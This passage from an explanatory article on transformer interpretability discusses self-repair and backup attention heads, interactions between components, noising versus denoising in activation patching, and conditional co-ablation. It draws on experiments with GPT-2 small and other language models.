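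Self-repair can also happen through changes in where heads attend, which a measure based on direct effects may miss. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, for example, Kamath and colleagues had to change many heads at once in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts to. The result comes from a single prompt, and they left closer study for future work. Varying the strength of the intervention and recording when each later head's attention begins to shift would show whether these heads respond only past a threshold or at every strength.

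### Why training produces it

Self-repair is puzzling because models aren't ablated in normal use, so parameters that only help after an ablation would seem to be wasted. The Chinchilla result shows that dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though it could still strengthen self-repair in models such as GPT-2. Dropout might also weaken standing opposition, since GPT-2 and Phi, the two model families in which Patrawala and colleagues found no opposition between neighbouring layers, both have dropout in their designs. With so few families, that could be a coincidence.

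McGrath and colleagues suggested that a natural form of dropout could explain self-repair. If training updates occasionally break a component, a network that can cope with the loss will perform better during the recovery. They present this as conjecture, and nobody has shown that components break often enough for the effect to matter.

Alternatively, self-repair may be a side effect of a useful behavior. Copy suppression improves GPT-2 small's calibration, so its confidence matches its accuracy more closely. A head that reduces overconfidence in a guess helps on ordinary text, and it will produce self-repair whenever an experimenter removes the source of that guess. Wang and colleagues had similarly speculated that the negative name movers hedge predictions to avoid high loss when the model is wrong. Repair by LayerNorm simply follows from the arithmetic of rescaling.

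Rushing and Nanda favour a broader account, the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the final prediction, and many layers act to reduce its remaining error. The first head able to correct part of that error does so and leaves a signal in the stream that the correction has been made. If an experimenter ablates that head, that part of the error remains, and a later head corrects it.

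Rushing and Nanda found some heads that, as this explanation predicts, seem to do less when their output is already present. When they added the output of one head in GPT-2 medium back into the residual stream that the head reads, its direct effect fell, and it fell further when they added more. But the direct effect of other heads rose in the same test, and later components don't seem to compensate at all for removing previous-token or induction heads. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some jobs may be too basic, or too demanding to duplicate, for several layers to share.

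Whatever the cause, compensation develops during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent opposition between neighbouring layers after 5% of training, but it appeared by 21% and then strengthened. Ahmad and colleagues found the same counterweights in the base versions of their four models, before instruction tuning. Relative to the damage, compensation was stronger in the base versions. In Qwen's base version, the strongest units restored 22% to 27% of the lost lead, compared with 9% to 10% in the tuned version.

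Patrawala and colleagues propose that one layer writes several candidate interpretations and the next removes those that don't fit the context. For example, at the token "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two. They have not tested this directly, though opposition becomes more frequent later in a text, where more context is available. They also point out that if changing the architecture reduced both the opposition and the model's loss, the opposition would look more like a drawback of the current design than an efficient way to compute.

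## Testing components one at a time

A search that removes one component at a time can miss backup heads, because removing a backup does little harm while the name movers still work. More generally, the effect of removing any component depends on which others are present, so a list of single effects may not predict the effect of removing several together.

### OR gates and AND gates

Suppose a model gives the right answer if either component A or component B is active, and both are active. Removing just one leaves the answer unchanged, but removing both destroys it. If the model instead needs A and B together, removing either one destroys the answer, so each appears responsible for all of it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe circuits as combinations of these OR and AND gates and a third type, the adder, in which each component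 contributes its own share. The table gives the damage from each removal as a fraction of the whole effect.

| Gate | Remove A | Remove B | Sum of the two | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| A AND B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Adder | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is the interaction term,

I_AB = E(A, B) − E(A) − E(B)

where E is the damage from removing the components in brackets. It is positive when components can stand in for each other and negative when they depend on each other. The two heads in the earlier example that together had to push a neuron's input above 1.5 form an AND gate, which is why their separate effects summed to twice the neuron's output.

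Larger groups add further terms. For three components,

E(A, B, C) = E(A) + E(B) + E(C) + I_AB + I_AC + I_BC + I_ABC

and in general the damage from removing a set M is the sum of a term I_T for every non-empty subset T of M, where

I_T = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) · E(R)

The sum covers every subset R of T, and vertical bars denote the number of components in a set. If each of three components can do a job alone, all the single and pairwise terms are zero and the whole effect is in I_ABC, so even testing every pair would miss it. The expansion has 2ⁿ − 1 terms for n components, so measuring them all is as impractical as ablating every possible set of heads.

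Researchers can still measure selected interaction terms. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) did this for the IOI circuit in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, replacing heads' outputs with their outputs on prompts with three different names. The S-inhibition heads form 36 pairs with the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads that supply them, and all 36 had a negative interaction, like an AND gate. One backup head, head 2 in layer 10, behaved more like part of an OR gate. Removing it lowered the result by 0.05 logits in the intact model but by 0.31 after the name movers were removed. Three other heads classed as backups had about the same effect in both cases.

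Groups of heads interact too. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit help a little while the circuit is working, since ablating them alone lowered the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, they push the output towards the wrong name, and ablating them as well raised the logit difference by 1.08.

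### Noising and denoising

The table of gates describes experiments that damage a working model. In activation patching, researchers call this noising, and they call the reverse, restoring normal activations in an altered run, denoising.

Noising finds both inputs of an AND gate, because damaging either one breaks the gate, but it finds neither input of an OR gate. Denoising finds both inputs of an OR gate, because restoring either one brings back the answer, but it finds neither input of an AND gate, because restoring only one does nothing.

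Most automated methods for finding circuits use noising. If such a method removes components one after another and leaves them out, it will keep only one input of each OR gate. The first input tested seems unnecessary, so the method removes it, which makes the second necessary. The order of testing therefore determines which input remains. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour needs only one input from each OR gate, so a model with ten two-input OR gates would have 1,024 equally small and faithful circuits. They also consider completeness, which they measure by how much removing the circuit from the model reduces performance. The smallest complete circuit needs every input of each OR gate but only one input from each AND gate, so looking for the smallest faithful circuit can sacrifice completeness, and vice versa.

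They search with both noising and denoising. They assign connections that only noising finds to AND gates, those that only denoising finds to OR gates, and those that both find to adders. The two searches need matching cut-offs, since a stricter cut-off for one makes some adders look like AND or OR gates.

Real heads rarely fit one gate exactly, but the difference between the two measurements still carries information. For a single component,

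noising effect − denoising effect = INT

where INT is the interaction between that component and everything that bypasses it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a striking case in head 9 of layer 9, a name mover in GPT-2 small. Restoring it in the altered run raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than any other head did. Damaging it in the normal run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29.

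Noising and denoising each missed a different part of the known circuit. Noising ranked all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in its top 26. Denoising ranked only one of them that high, because their signals have little effect unless the heads that use them are also working normally. Denoising ranked the four backup heads that most resemble name movers between 4th and 12th, while noising ranked them between 15th and 128th.

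How much the direction matters depends on the two prompts. In GPT-2 small, the noising and denoising rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the altered prompt changes one word from singular to plural. For IOI the correlation was 0.919 when the altered prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. It fell to 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 for the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL. The mathematics predicts this dependence on the prompts, since

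|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (largest curvature)

where δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it, and the curvature is that of the rest of the model. Similar prompts make both changes small.

Choosing similar prompts just to make the rankings agree would be a mistake. With swapped names, all four induction heads fell out of the top 26 under noising, including one that had ranked second with unrelated names. Both prompts in a swapped pair contain a repeated name, so comparing them misses some of the components that detect repetition.

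Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from written programs with a tool called Tracr. Interactions are also scarce in these models. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction for any component they tested. A method's success on them is therefore weak evidence that it can handle the interactions in trained models.

### What the replacement decides

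Besides the direction of patching, an experimenter has to choose what to ablate and what to put in its place. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six such choices, and no two of the seven earlier studies it compares made all six the same way. Wang and colleagues reported 87% faithfulness for the IOI circuit after mean-ablating whole heads at particular token positions. Ablating individual connections instead, which better suits a circuit defined by its connections, gave a median well above 100%. Some other combinations of choices gave scores below zero, meaning the isolated circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one.

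The score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Averaging percentages also gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit. The percentages varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can therefore include some prompts where the circuit's logit difference is far larger than the model's and others where the circuit fails.

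Which circuit is correct can also depend on the replacement used. One compiled model outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". Its attention head uses a direct connection from the input only to learn the position of each token, and positions are the same for every input of a given length. Resample ablation leaves that information intact, so the connection looks unnecessary, whereas zero ablation deletes it and makes the connection look essential. Earlier researchers treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct when they tested three search methods that used resample ablation or an approximation to it, and all three seemed to make mistakes. But versions of these methods that tested connections recovered the resample-ablation circuit perfectly.

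Neither circuit is wrong here, because they are answers to different questions. For IOI, a circuit found with zero ablation would include whatever makes the model predict a name as the next word, whereas the usual mean ablation treats that as given. With resample ablation, the strength of the intervention also depends on which replacement prompt the researcher happens to draw, as Ahmad and colleagues point out.

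### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even when every experimental choice is fixed, there may be more than one answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. One computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons. They ran each of its possible subnetworks alone and found 85 that always gave the right answer. For each of these circuits, they found an average of 535.8 ways to label its neurons as logic gates consistent with the neurons' activations.

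They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two different algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons whose activations matched the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

The first count exaggerates the disagreement somewhat, because it treats two circuits as different even if they differ by only one connection. The perfect match with two algorithms is harder to dismiss. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

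These networks are far simpler than a language model, and a model that has to do many things with limited space might allow fewer alternatives. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why. Their largest example, a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, and they could not search the rest of it.

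As with the shortcuts in cross-layer transcoders, whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Any of the circuits might be enough to predict outputs, but not to learn which steps the model takes.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers making causal claims should state the assumptions those claims depend on. A claim based on activation patching, for example, assumes that the circuit includes every relevant route, that patching does not activate a dormant parallel route, and that the chosen score captures the behaviour. High faithfulness does not establish any of these. Lin and Liu want authors to list such assumptions in a numbered section, either test each main one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed.

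To show the need, they audited ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on its assumptions, although six discussed them partly. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separating the score from the assumptions behind it. Three did this in part, and two separated the score from the assumptions. In a second audit, of 30 papers, two coders again found no section on assumptions. Between 19 and 26 of those papers used a score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how the auditors settled disagreements.

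These counts make the audits look like stronger evidence than they are. One person coded the first ten papers, which Lin and Liu picked rather than sampled at random. For the other 30, the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which cannot show whether the main text contains a section on assumptions. The coders also agreed poorly on how much each paper disclosed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

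Lin and Liu also criticise Wang and colleagues for not considering parallel routes. This seems unfair, since Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by ablating groups. But the recommendation doesn't depend on the counts, and the results on noising and replacement values support it independently. A reader who doesn't know the direction of patching or the replacement value can't tell which kind of circuit a paper has found. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might fill such sections with boilerplate.

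### Removing the known circuit first

Researchers who already know part of a circuit can look for its backups without testing every combination. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method of the same name that removes the known part first and then tests every other component. The three name movers and eight backups in GPT-2 small show why this helps. The table shows how far the IOI margin falls, in logits, from its original value of 2.57.

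| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the effects of removing individual heads roughly add up. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, and random sets of eleven heads show no such excess.

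The method measures each candidate head u twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen primary set S, here the three name movers. If z is the model's vector of logits, with a subscript for whatever the experimenter has removed, the two effects are

d(u) = z − z_u

d(u | S) = z_S − z_(S and u)

and the score is

score(u) = V(d(u | S)) − V(d(u))

V measures the size of a change in the logits. For one prompt,

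V(d) = Σᵢ pᵢ (dᵢ − d̄)²

where pᵢ is the intact model's probability for token i and d̄ is the average change, weighted by those probabilities. V is thus a weighted variance, and adding the same amount to every logit, which would not alter the prediction, leaves it unchanged. The experimenter averages V over prompts and doesn't need to know the right answers. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, and a backup scores above zero.

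Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can be insufficient for this job. Their example has a backup b and an irrelevant component n, both with an activation of 1. The logits are

z = z_base + [q + (1 − q) · b] · w

where w is the direction that supports the answer, and q is 1 with the primary set in place and 0 without it. With q = 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b does. Removing b changes nothing and its gradient is zero, exactly as for n, which doesn't appear in the formula. Any score that uses only a component's own activation, gradient and ablation effect must therefore rate b and n the same. With q = 0, b supplies the whole of w, and removing it destroys the answer.

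The second measurement also avoids the expansion over subsets, because the difference d(u | S) − d(u) equals the sum of every interaction term that joins u to one or more members of S. With three name movers, there are seven such terms for each candidate. The method gives their total without measuring them individually, so it cannot show whether some of them cancelled. Testing 141 candidates takes 283 runs in addition to the intact one.

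On the IOI circuit, conditional co-ablation recovered the eight backup heads with an AUC of 0.941. Single ablation scored 0.603, and the best gradient-based score from the intact model, a version of AtP*, scored 0.665. Measuring heads only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, so most of the improvement came from comparing the two conditions. The result also depended on the primary set, since the AUC averaged only about 0.40 when Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, whose removal did similar damage.

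Because only eight of the 141 candidates are backups, a ranking with an AUC of 0.941 can still place many other heads near the top. Four of its top eight heads were backups. Two other measurements of the intact model also did far better than the gradient-based scores. Ranking heads by how closely their activity followed that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by attention to the correct name gave 0.96. Neither result contradicts the proof, since the first compares heads with one another and the second uses knowledge of the task. The backups in GPT-2 small are also not perfectly dormant. As Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in four equal steps, the damage from removing a backup rose by almost the same amount each time, in line with the dose law.

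The top eight heads accounted for some of the repair. After the name movers were removed, holding these heads at their original outputs caused a further loss of 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 for random heads. Gong and colleagues also measured incompleteness, the difference between how much the full model and an isolated circuit lose when the name movers are removed. If the full model loses 0.3 and the circuit loses 0.8, incompleteness is 0.5. Adding the top eight heads to a circuit without backups reduced incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, lower than the 0.30 for the published circuit. Heads chosen only for their effect after the removal reduced it further, to 0.18, but removing them was a poorer match for removing the real backups, so a low score doesn't prove that a researcher has found the right heads.

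### Where single ablation is good enough

Other models have no agreed list of backup heads, so Gong and colleagues used a different test on eight of them. They took the four strongest induction heads as the primary set, used each method to choose ten more, and removed all fourteen. The table shows the damage to the model's predictions of repeated random tokens, as a multiple of the damage when the ten extra heads were chosen at random.

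| Model | Conditional co-ablation | Single ablation | AtP* | Next ten induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.41 | 4.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 7.68 | 6.94 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.12 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.46 | 3.15 | 22.36 | 3.68 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 3.52 | 4.05 |
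| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.89 | 3.82 | 2.11 | 1.84 |

Conditional co-ablation beat random choice in every model, but single ablation beat conditional co-ablation in three. Averaged over model families, conditional co-ablation scored 6.70, against 4.20 for single ablation and 6.86 for AtP*. Without Qwen, conditional co-ablation averages 3.55, below single ablation's 4.41. The test favours single ablation because ablating a head that matters in the intact model adds to the damage whether or not the head is a backup, and conditional co-ablation deliberately subtracts that importance.

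A more basic limit is that the method needs a primary set. On IOI, a set with only one name mover still gave an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the full set reduced it to 0.74. Someone also has to find the primary set first, usually by testing components one at a time. If two heads duplicate each other perfectly, ablating either one alone does nothing, so neither would enter the set and the method could not use one to find the other. Denoising could find such a pair.

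Ablating one component at a time is therefore still a sensible first step. It takes little compute, and for narrow contrasts such as singular against plural, it ranks the heads of GPT-2 small almost exactly as denoising does. A large effect is good evidence that the behaviour depends on the component under the chosen conditions, but a small effect is much weaker evidence that the component is irrelevant. Adding up small effects can also badly underestimate the effect of removing the components together. This happened with the sign errors in Qwen 2.5 72B, where removing five layers together had a larger effect than their separate effects could explain.

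Repeating the test in the other direction doubles the compute and exposes many of these cases, but not all. The effects of noising and denoising head 2 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small differed by only 0.07 logits, so the head would have appeared to act independently. The experimenters found its role as a backup only when they removed the name movers as a group.
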